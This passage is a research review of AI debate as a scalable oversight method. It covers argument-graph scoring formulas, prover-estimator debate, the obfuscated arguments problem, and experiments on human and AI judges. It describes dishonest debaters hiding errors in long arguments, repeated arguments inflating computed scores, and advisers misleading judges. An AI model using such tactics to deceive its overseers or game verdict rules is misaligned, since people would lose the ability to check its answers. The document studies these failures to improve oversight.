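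Wang and colleagues then gave judges misleading arguments built from genuine evidence and measured how often a right verdict became wrong. For the large model Qwen3-VL-235B, the rate was 8.4% when it saw only the misleading side and 1.6% when it saw both sides. For the much smaller GLM-4.1V, the rates were 57.6% and 10.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 was hard to mislead either way, at 0.8% and 1.6%. So even when quotations are verified, an opponent is still needed, at least for judges that are easy to mislead. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) had already suggested using an adversary to find quotations that the first side left out.

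The opponent has to find the right quotation, though. Khan and colleagues examined the debates in which human judges chose the wrong answer. In 67% of them, the debater arguing for the right answer chose poor quotations, and in 26% the right answer was hard to show by quotation.

Somebody has to choose the sources, and they may be unreliable. The system in the 2022 paper, for example, quoted pages found through Google Search, and an exact quote from a false page doesn't show that a claim is true. A larger collection of sources isn't always safer. Pavlíček and colleagues tested 65 claims that the available evidence could neither support nor refute. With a small collection of selected passages, the system correctly withheld judgment on 49 of them. With all of Wikipedia, it did so on only 14, usually because the judge found a related passage and treated it as decisive. The rules didn't prevent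 this because they relied on the judge's view of what each passage showed.

Restricting the debaters to a fixed collection of sources avoids some of these errors, but it gives authority to whoever chooses the collection. If the collection omits an exception to a legal rule, neither side can cite the exception, and the verdict will still look well supported. An auditor therefore needs to know how the developer chose the sources as well as which ones the debaters used.

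### Questions that evidence cannot settle

Even factual questions require a standard of proof that the evidence does not provide. In four of the cases Pavlíček and colleagues examined, the sources showed that a claim had come from a satirical or fabricated news site. The human annotators counted the claim as refuted, but the AI judge answered that there was not enough information, because the sources contained nothing about the event itself. Both positions are defensible, so a developer has to choose between them before anyone can say whether the judge was right.

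Questions of value leave more for the judge to decide. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a company dismissed a worker fairly. A program can check the notice period in the law and the wording of her contract. If the company followed both, one side may still argue that the dismissal was unfair because she had worked there for twenty years. The judge has to decide how much that should count, since no quotation can settle it.

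The evidence-locked rule would handle this question badly. A text search might certify the answer "fair" because the word appears in the contract. If no answer had a certificate, the rule would return the majority answer, which would leave the decision to a majority of the models that produced the candidates, and they have no obvious right to decide what is fair.

A better arrangement would use checks to settle the facts and bar the judge from ruling against them. The judge would then weigh the remaining considerations and record the reasons, or decline to rule if the developer wants a person to decide. An auditor could check whether the judge overlooked a relevant fact or treated similar cases differently, but could not compare the verdict with a correct answer.

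## Computing the verdict from the structure of the argument

Two judges may weigh a worker's twenty years of service differently, and the same judge may weigh them differently on another day. A formula avoids this because it always returns the same verdict for the same inputs. To use one, a developer first turns the debate into an argument graph, with points for arguments and arrows showing which arguments support or attack others. The formula then calculates the strength of the main claim, taking every argument into account.

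### From transcript to verdict

In the dispute over the worker's dismissal, one debater argues that she received a written warning and that the company observed the notice period. The other replies that her long service called for more patience. A person or, more often, a language model has to separate these arguments, decide what each one supports or attacks, and give each a base score, which is its strength from 0 to 1 before other arguments affect it. Here the claim that the dismissal was fair has a base score of 0.5. The warning (0.8) and the notice period (0.5) support it, and her long service (0.6) attacks it.

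A common formula for the next step is DF-QuAD, which Rago, Toni and colleagues published in 2016 in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*. It combines the strengths of all the supporters into one number, *S*, and those of all the attackers into another, *A*:

*S* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)… and *A* = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…

Each further supporter closes part of the remaining distance to 1, and a claim without supporters has an *S* of 0. The formula then moves the claim up or down from its base score *b*:

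- strength = *b* + (1 − *b*)(*S* − *A*) if *S* is at least as large as *A*
- strength = *b* − *b*(*A* − *S*) if *A* is larger

In the example, *S* is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 and *A* is 0.6. The claim ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, so the verdict is that the dismissal was fair.

Suppose the worker's side shows that the company sent the warning to the wrong address. This argument has a strength of 0.75 and attacks the warning, not the main claim. The calculation starts with the arguments that nothing else supports or attacks and works towards the main claim, so the warning's strength changes first, to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.2. *S* falls to 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which equals *A*, and the main claim's strength returns to 0.50.

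| | Warning | *S* | *A* | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new attack | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| After the new attack | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 |

Anyone who disagrees with this result can see which number they would change. For instance, if they would give the argument about the address only 0.5, the warning keeps a strength of 0.4 and the claim ends at 0.55.

The developer still has to decide what a strength of exactly 0.50 means. Some systems count it as true. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) sets two thresholds and returns "uncertain" for any strength between them.

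Small details of a formula can reward bad arguments. QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD, counted only the attackers' effect when a claim had no supporters, but averaged the effects of both sides when it had both attackers and supporters. A claim that started at 0.5 and had one attacker of strength 0.6 therefore ended at 0.2, and adding a supporter of strength zero raised it to 0.35. With DF-QuAD, the score stays at 0.2 after the same addition.

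### Computed verdicts compared with a model's verdicts

In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) tested this method on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about the outcomes of human debates, such as whether the petitioner won a court case. The debates came from six collections, including online arguments, public debates before an audience, US Supreme Court cases and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles. The researchers removed voting results and announcements of the winner from the texts.

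For each speaker, an AI agent wrote one argument for or against the claim from that speaker's perspective. Each agent then wrote two more arguments, one supporting and one attacking an argument from the first round. A debate with five speakers produced a graph of 16 points, including the claim. The language model behind the agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored every argument and, separately, every link. A second model, Perplexity Decider, which returns a score instead of text, read the original debate and supplied the claim's base score. DF-QuAD then computed the claim's final strength from these scores, with each argument's strength multiplied by the score of its link.

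| What decides | What it uses | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | Graph, scores and Perplexity Decider's base score | 78.41% |
| Perplexity Decider | Original debate | 76.99% |
| DeepSeek | Graph, scores and the same base score | 75.07% |
| DF-QuAD | Graph and scores, with a base score of 0.5 | 74.75% |
| DeepSeek | Original debate | 74.38% |
| DeepSeek | Text of the agents' arguments | 73.92% |

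The fairest comparison is between the formula and the model that read the graph, because both had the same information. The formula gave about 73 more correct verdicts. So once a graph and its scores exist, calculating the verdict seems to work better than asking a model to decide it from them.

However, much of the formula's accuracy comes from the base score, which is itself a model's verdict on the debate. When the claim started at a neutral 0.5 instead, the formula did worse than Perplexity Decider alone. The graph is better seen here as a correction to that model's verdict, and it added only about 31 correct verdicts. It helped most when the model was unsure. When the model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 33.

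One of the corrected cases was a public debate on allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport. Perplexity Decider gave the side in favour a 0.385 chance of winning over more of the audience, although that side had gained 19 points. Two rebuttals in the graph, which questioned whether emotional anecdotes would convert undecided voters, raised the final strength from 0.49 to 0.53 and reversed the verdict. The agents had written these rebuttals. Han and colleagues let the agents add reasons from their own knowledge, so a computed verdict can depend on an argument that nobody made in the debate.

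These accuracy figures also measure how often the method picked the debate's winner, whereas a judge in scalable oversight has to identify the correct answer. Han and colleagues tried a related formula on fact-checking questions, which have correct answers. In four of six settings, the formula was less accurate than a model that simply read the retrieved evidence. In the worst case, it scored 69.51% against the model's 78.23%.

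For fact-checking, they preferred a method in which the rule's result is only advice to the model. When two sources contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the less credible one. The rule accepts every source that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those sources attack, then accepts any source whose attackers it has rejected, and so on. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline mentioned a burn, but the article beneath it and a correction elsewhere attributed the hole to violent vomiting. The model answered yes from the evidence alone, but correctly answered no after seeing the credibility scores and which sources the rule had accepted. This method reached 80.33% on the collection where the formula did worst.

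Freedman and colleagues try to make the formula's verdicts more accurate by training the models that supply its inputs. One model writes the arguments and another scores them, and training adjusts both so that the computed verdict matches the correct label. The trained system beat earlier graph methods and was competitive with models that answer directly. However, this training needs known answers. It also aims mainly at the final verdict, so a score can help produce the correct verdict without being a fair measure of the argument.

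### Can a model follow such a rule unaided?

If a model could apply the rule while reading the transcript, nobody would need to draw the graph. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, could do this. The models read debates as plain lists of arguments and ranked the arguments by strength. The paper compared each ranking with the one QuAD produced from a human-drawn graph in which every argument started at 0.5.

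A correlation of 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. On 19 short debates, the average correlation was 0.11 with a plain instruction and 0.46 when the models first saw three debates with the reasoning worked out. With the same three examples, the average on the script of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men* was 0.43 for an act with 11 arguments, but 0.33 and 0.28 for acts with 39 and 33. Reordering the arguments in the short debates, without changing how they related to each other, lowered the correlation for Llama 3 70B from 0.45 to 0.34, so the model had apparently relied partly on who spoke after whom.

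Newer models may well do better. A low correlation shows only that the models judged differently from QuAD, and they may still have judged well. But a developer who wants a particular rule should run it as a program, since a model that has read about the rule may apply a different one.

### Where judgment returns

One of those short debates, about random breath tests for drivers, shows how much the formula's result depends on the choices of whoever draws the graph. Every argument has a base score of 0.5, and the last column gives its strength under DF-QuAD.

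| | Argument | Link | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random tests deter drunk driving | Main claim | 0.48 |
| 2 | A European review found that drivers' perceived risk of detection matters | Supports 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Many countries with random tests saw no real fall in drunk driving | Attacks 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | A survey in Maryland found no deterrent effect | Supports 3 | 0.50 |
| 5 | US states with checkpoints had 20% fewer alcohol-related crashes | Supports 1 | 0.25 |
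| 6 | Hardened drunk drivers respond least to legal incentives | Attacks 5 | 0.50 |
| 7 | Canada's justice department found random tests more effective than other measures | Supports 1 | 0.25 |
| 8 | Police caught most drunk drivers in other ways | Attacks 7 | 0.50 |

The main claim ends just below 0.5 and fails. But argument 6 may not attack argument 5, because it explains why some drivers ignore the tests, and crashes may still have fallen by 20%. Removing that attack leaves argument 5 at its strength of 0.5 and raises the main claim to 0.53, so the claim succeeds. The claim also succeeds, at 0.51, if the attack stays but the crash figures get a base score of 0.8 because they come from a public health agency.

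Both changes are reasonable, and the formula gives no basis for choosing between them. This collection's annotators did not always agree on the links either. Their agreement was 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. A developer who has a language model draw and score the graph therefore still relies on a judge, but at an earlier step. The advantage is that the judging now consists of small, visible decisions that somebody can check one at a time.

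### Checking the graph

Developers usually give this checking to another language model. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, asked which parts of the checking a simple program could do better. They copied 112 human-annotated argument graphs and inserted faults such as a missing field, a link to a nonexistent argument, or a circle of arguments that each supported the next. A circle matters because DF-QuAD has to start from arguments that no other argument affects.

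The AI reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, caught between 93% and 100% of each kind of fault in all three of its attempts. However, it objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and on 6.2% of the correct graphs it changed its verdict between identical requests. A program that checks the same properties makes neither mistake, and took about a millisecond per graph, while the model took almost three seconds.

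Some of the false alarms occurred because the reviewer misread exceptions, which are statements that block an argument, as support. The same mistake in the graph itself could do a lot of damage. If the dismissal graph showed the wrong address as support for the warning, the claim would end at 0.69 instead of 0.50.

Bąba and Chudziak propose checking in layers. One program looks for structural faults in a graph of the argument, and a second tests whether the main claim survives the attacks in the graph. A language model then checks only whether the graph matches the text. Agents debate the cases the model is unsure about, and people decide any that remain. So far the researchers have compared only the first layer with the AI reviewer, on graphs of three to ten points.

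Their results are a good reason to use a program wherever a property has an exact definition. They do not help with the disputed link in the breath-test debate, which has no structural flaw. Bąba and Chudziak note that existing systems compute verdicts from graphs without checking the base scores or whether each link should count as support or attack, although these inputs decide close cases.

### Following one branch of the argument

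In recursive debate, by contrast, a person decides the verdict, and the structure of the argument determines what that person sees. In the debate about the sum of eight numbers, for example, each split narrowed the dispute until an easy question remained.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. One debater submits a large change to a program, and the other, the critic, says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first debater traces the calculation step by step. The critic disputes one step, which calls a function from a shared library. The first debater cites the library's documentation, and the critic answers that the company runs a different version. A person can now settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the program.

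The debaters follow a single branch because the whole argument may be too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system's calculation can be short even when a version that people could check would be impossibly long.

The verdict depends on the critic knowing which branch contains the mistake, and the obfuscated arguments problem arises when the critic doesn't know. Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in 2020, in the experiments they describe in *Debate update*. People debated physics questions, and dishonest debaters could often build long arguments with an error that neither side could locate.

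The dishonest debater picks a smaller claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that has about an even chance of being true if the overall answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim implies the answer, then defends it in the same way with further claims. After enough repetitions, the argument contains so many plausible claims, some of them false, that it can support almost anything.

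Prime numbers provide a cleaner example. Alice says that a very large number is prime, but it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so both know that one of the ten claims is false. But Bob would have to factor the number to find the false claim in every round, and nobody knows a fast way to factor such a number on an ordinary computer.

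A judge can't simply rule against any argument in which the critic is confident of a hidden mistake, because a dishonest critic could say the same about an honest argument. Checking a few steps rarely helps, since an honest argument always passes and a dishonest one almost always does. If one step in a thousand is false, checking a hundred at random misses it nine times in ten. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might see through the prime number trick, because the proof behind the quick test is much easier to examine than the ten claims. In the physics debates, they saw no such difference between the honest and dishonest arguments. They concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors, and that many important decisions don't rest on such arguments.

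### Estimating where the mistake might be

Prover-estimator debate changes Bob's task so that he no longer has to find the mistake. Each round has three steps:

1. Alice, the prover, splits the current claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely they are to be true.
3. Alice chooses one whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.

The debate then moves to that claim. When it reaches a question that a person can answer, Alice's reward is

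*a* × (*h* − *p*),

where *p* is Bob's probability, *h* is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 if not, and *a* is 1 if Alice said "too low" and −1 if she said "too high". Bob receives the opposite. Earlier rounds use the same formula, but there Bob's new estimates take the place of the person's answer, so Bob pays for contradicting himself. Alice also gets a reward at the start if her answer agrees with one drawn at random according to Bob's first estimate.

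In the prime number example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that he has no idea which, so he gives each a probability of 0.9. If Alice picks one and says "too high", she gains 0.9 one time in ten and loses 0.1 nine times in ten, so her average gain is zero. She cannot do better without knowing where the factor is. Bob's estimates imply that her main claim is false, so she also does not get the reward for agreeing with him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find, with effort comparable to Alice's, estimates on which she gains almost nothing on average over many questions.

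The same freedom would help a dishonest Bob against some honest arguments. Suppose Alice has a correct proof with 100 necessary steps. Bob says that exactly one step is false and gives each step a 0.99 probability of being true. He has rejected the proof, yet he is wrong by only 0.01 on any step that Alice could choose, so she earns almost nothing by being right.

The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that *ρ*, the measure of sensitivity in Li and colleagues' protocol, is small. If each smaller claim has at most probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability *ρε* of being wrong. For the 100-step proof, *ρ* is 100. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error because it defined stability differently, and the 2026 version corrects this.

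Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. A fragile argument loses even if it is correct, so the protocol excludes most of mathematics. They suggest leaving mathematical steps to a proof checker such as Lean and using the protocol for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

It is unclear whether models can learn to play this game. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on questions about long passages, with larger models in place of the person at the end. Training did not reliably improve Bob's estimates and hardly changed Alice's behaviour. In one debate after training, her smaller claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and Bob's probabilities stayed near 0.5. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in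 the theory and what this kind of training can teach, but models that cannot break a claim into relevant parts are a poor test of that explanation. The debates were also short and contained no deliberately hidden mistakes, so they did not test the problem the protocol is meant to solve.

### When several arguments are really one

In the dismissal example, the claim stood at 0.50 after the new attack. Suppose the company's side now adds that it "gave her all the notice the law requires", which only restates the argument about the notice period. If the graph includes this as a separate supporter of 0.5, *S* rises from 0.6 to 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.8. The claim then rises to 0.60, so the company wins by repeating an argument it had already made.

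DF-QuAD treats every supporter as a new reason. Freedman and colleagues train their scoring model to give paraphrases similar scores, but two paraphrases with identical scores still count as two reasons unless someone notices that they make the same argument and merges them.

A careful reader can spot restatements. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a harder case, in which ten research papers each provide evidence that a new AI system has no hidden goals. The papers use different experiments, but they all assume the same theory of how such systems behave. If that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten may fail.

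Suppose ten papers support a claim and each deserves a strength of 0.3. DF-QuAD gives them a combined strength of 0.97 and raises the claim from 0.5 to 0.99. If the papers amount to a single argument, the claim should rise only to 0.65. Even a good rebuttal has little effect. An opponent who casts doubt on the theory with an argument of strength 0.75 must attach it to all ten papers. This lowers each paper to 0.075, but their combined support still leaves the claim at 0.77.

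Some formulas count only the strongest supporter and the strongest attacker. *Higher-Order Quadripolar Argumentation Framework and Encoded Semantics* (2026) contrasts such a rule with one that lets arguments accumulate. Under the strongest-only rule, repeating an argument adds no support, but ten independent experiments also count for no more than one. The right weight for additional arguments usually lies between these two rules and depends on how the evidence was produced, which the graph does not show.

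Recursive debate has a related difficulty. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that debate works by breaking a claim into a deductive argument, whose parts combine in an obvious way, whereas an assessment of a new system's safety combines many probabilities that depend on one another. Prover-estimator debate can represent some of this dependence, because Bob estimates the probability of every combination of true and false claims and so can say that two claims are either both true or both false. But ten claims already have 1,024 combinations, and the proven limit on Bob's effort grows with the cube of that number.

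AI systems may make the problem worse by producing more research from models that share training data and weights. This sharing can also give AI judges the same blind spots. One proposed remedy is to have an agent replace a large body of papers with a few new studies that capture what the papers found, so that people have less to combine, but they would then have to trust the agent's choice of studies. Another is to map the dependencies in diagrams called Bayesian networks, as engineers sometimes do in safety cases. This works for known dependencies, but others may appear only when more than two papers are considered together, and an opponent in a debate can raise them only after noticing them.

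## Do judges decide more accurately after hearing a debate?

A debate is worth holding only if the judge decides more accurately with it than without it. Researchers compare judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy alone or after consultancy, in which a single AI advises them. Consultancy is easier to beat, because a bad adviser can make a judge less accurate than having no adviser. Most of these experiments used debaters that had not been trained to persuade the judge, and such training may change the results.

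### Why hidden texts gave better results

The first experiments found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022), people saw one argument for each of two answers to a question about a long text, and the arguments did not make them more accurate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) added a round of counter-arguments by professional writers. The judges had up to five minutes with the text for each decision. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the text and some extracts from it, and 72.2% when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could easily be chance.

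Results were better when judges could not read the text. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people, many of them from a university debating team, argued about science-fiction stories that the judge had not seen. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. General knowledge was almost no help with fiction, and in 91% of the debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters a few months later. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88% and of AI judges from 48% to 76%, while consultancy raised them only to 78% and 54%.

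A judge who cannot see the text starts with almost no evidence, so every accurate quotation is new information. The debaters search the text for the judge, and because they argue for opposite answers, the judge gets the best passages on both sides. A judge who can read the text could have found those passages without the debaters. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4-Turbo answered correctly 92.5% of the time when it read the whole story and 75.6% when it read only the debate.

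The control groups also differed. In the two-turn study, judges who saw no arguments still saw the extracts the writers had picked, so the experiment measured only what the arguments added. Khan and colleagues' unaided judges saw only the question and the answers. Part of the improvement in that study may therefore have come from the quotations, which a neutral search tool could also have supplied.

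In a 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on nine sets of questions, some of which relied on a text hidden from the judge. On those, most judges did better after a debate than alone, though they did better still when they could read the text themselves. On mathematics, logic and science questions with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 did slightly better after a debate than alone (*p* = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse after a debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself.

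Hiding the text from the judge is a fair model of some real oversight, such as when a supervisor has no time to read the thousands of files an AI agent has produced. But it does not test the harder case, in which the judge has all the material and still cannot tell whether the answer is right.

### People who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues tested people on facts they might already know or be wrong about. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then decided they were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds. Each participant chose a statement, read one debate and chose again.

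Among 92 people who heard a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). Among another 80, who instead questioned a single adviser (a setup called consultancy), it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Consultancy still raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than debate produced. After a debate, accuracy improved most among people who began with a false general belief, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%.

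A third group of 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not statistically distinguishable from guessing. This result does not establish that debate changes people's wider beliefs about a topic, though it may.

The improvement after debate is also better supported than debate's lead over consultancy. At the end, 53 of 92 people were right in the debate group and 39 of 80 in the consultancy group. The gap of nine percentage points could be due to chance in groups this small.

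A larger experiment also found that debate helped judges more than consultancy did. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half agreed with the scientific consensus and half were sceptical of it. GPT-4o played the debaters and the adviser, and could cite sources. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

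Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and only 4.7 points for the sceptics, which was not statistically significant. But debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The leads differed because the lone adviser in consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptics more accurate.

Both experiments also recorded who changed their minds. The published figures give these totals:

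| | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

People corrected wrong answers about as often after hearing a lone adviser as after hearing a debate. Debate did better because it led far fewer people to give up right answers.

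How much this matters depends on how often the adviser is wrong. In both experiments, the adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, people chose the right answer in 84% of the sessions in which the adviser defended it and in 37% of the others. If those rates held, an adviser who was right 70% of the time would leave people as accurate as the debates did. The threshold is probably somewhat higher, because an adviser that chooses its own answer will tend to be wrong on the harder questions, where judges are easier to mislead. Kenton and colleagues saw signs of this with AI judges.

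### Trusting a system that is usually right

Another problem is that people may stop checking an adviser that is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Confirmation Bias* with 106 freelancers who answered questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. They first estimated the probability that each of two answers was correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always correct, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

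GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, so they would have done just as well by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave. Research made them more confident in its answers on average, even when those answers were wrong. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Many participants treated the absence of contradicting evidence as confirmation. One wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The list may have helped little because, for the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the list's suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer.

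Recchia and colleagues also ran a small test of debate, in which 192 people discussed questions with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who only talked with it and 73% for those who also read an argument for each answer. The arguments may have helped slightly, but not enough to make people more accurate than the model alone. The debate had only one round, without rebuttals, and the researchers say the test shows little about longer debates.

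Deference may also explain an influential 2022 result from Bowman and colleagues, who found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on a test of factual knowledge, people who got a question right had exchanged fewer messages with the model than people who got it wrong. Accuracy was highest when people had not consulted the model at all. This suggests that people answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

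That strategy can outscore both the person and the model without anyone judging an argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 60, for an expected score of 55. A model answers 75 of the 100 correctly, including 45 of the 60 the person does not know. If the person accepts the model's answers on those 60, the joint score is 85. But developers need scalable oversight for questions whose answers the person does not know, and on those questions alone the joint score is the same as the model's.

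Debate gives people a reason to doubt the system, but it does not remove confirmation bias. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people who started with low confidence corrected 61.5% of their wrong answers after a debate, compared with 33.3% for people who started with high confidence. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had helped people more than open consultancy with a leading model as the adviser. Most debate experiments with people had used a weaker comparison, in which the adviser is wrong half the time.

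### AI judges that may already know the answer

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to eight AI models. The table shows the results for models that weren't told what to believe, with the human result for comparison.

| Judge | Before debate (%) | After debate (%) | Change (points) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.30 | 57.61 | +16.3 | 0.028 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93 | 95.96 | +3.0 | 0.16 |
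| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84 | 91.33 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85 | 90.40 | +5.6 | 0.044 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36 | 84.85 | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26 | 78.95 | −6.3 | 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.40 | 62.80 | −11.6 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.20 | 58.60 | −9.6 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.30 | 47.50 | −24.8 | < 0.01 |

People's accuracy improved the most after a debate, but most of the AI judges were still much more accurate. Even Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy seems to have fallen, was right far more often after a debate than people were. As Carro and colleagues point out, this is probably because the relevant facts were in the models' training data. A developer who needed verdicts on these questions should therefore prefer a strong model without a debate to a person with one. The models would lose that advantage on questions whose answers are not in their training data.

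High starting accuracy also leaves little room for improvement. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 15.2% of the questions before the debates and 9.6% after, so it made 37% fewer errors, while people made 28% fewer. By this measure, GPT-5.2 benefited at least as much as people did, so the results do not show that AI judges in general cannot learn from debates.

The smallest models tended to favor whichever argument they read first. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. Llama's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 42.4%. This bias explains much of their apparent loss of accuracy from debate. Showing each debate in both orders reveals the bias and balances it out in the average, but individual verdicts remain unreliable.

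Carro and colleagues tested only one model, Claude Sonnet 4, with both debate and consultancy, and debate was not clearly better. The model's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancies, about as much as it fell after debates.

To get AI judges that began with mistakes like people's, the researchers instructed the models to hold a false general belief about the topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% and GPT-4o's from 17.7% to 26.8%, but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. These numbers are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction. Rahman and colleagues instead gave AI judges human-like personas with their own beliefs. These judges were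 right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without personas.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge must revise an existing belief. This is consistent with the good results when judges could not see the text, and with the small changes in models that already knew the facts. It does not explain why people with false beliefs improved so much, unless they also learned new information from the debates.

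### When a critic helps a weaker model

Elasky and colleagues hid nothing from the judge. In each pair of models, copies of the stronger one served as proposer and critic, and the weaker one judged. They compared this setup with open consultancy on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles.

They measured the judges by macro-F1 because accuracy can flatter a judge that approves everything. For each of the two possible verdicts, "right" and "wrong",

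F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For the verdict "wrong", precision is the share of rejected solutions that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "right" and "wrong". If 60% of the solutions are right, a judge that approves them all has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 0.375, because its F1 for "wrong" is zero.

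Debate helped in three of the five model pairings. The last two columns, based on a review of transcripts, show how often judges that reached correct verdicts had checked the solution themselves.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points of macro-F1) | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
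| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, it was about as good as the judge or slightly worse. Success depended on this gap between the critic and the judge. Whether the critic is better at checking solutions than at producing them does not alone predict whether debate will help, because this was true of the critic in every pairing.

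In the three successful pairings, the judges also tested the critic's objections, for example by working through an input on which the critic said the program would fail. In the other two, they mostly summarised what the critic had said and checked less for themselves than they did without a critic. Debate helped mainly by getting judges to reject wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected stayed about the same.

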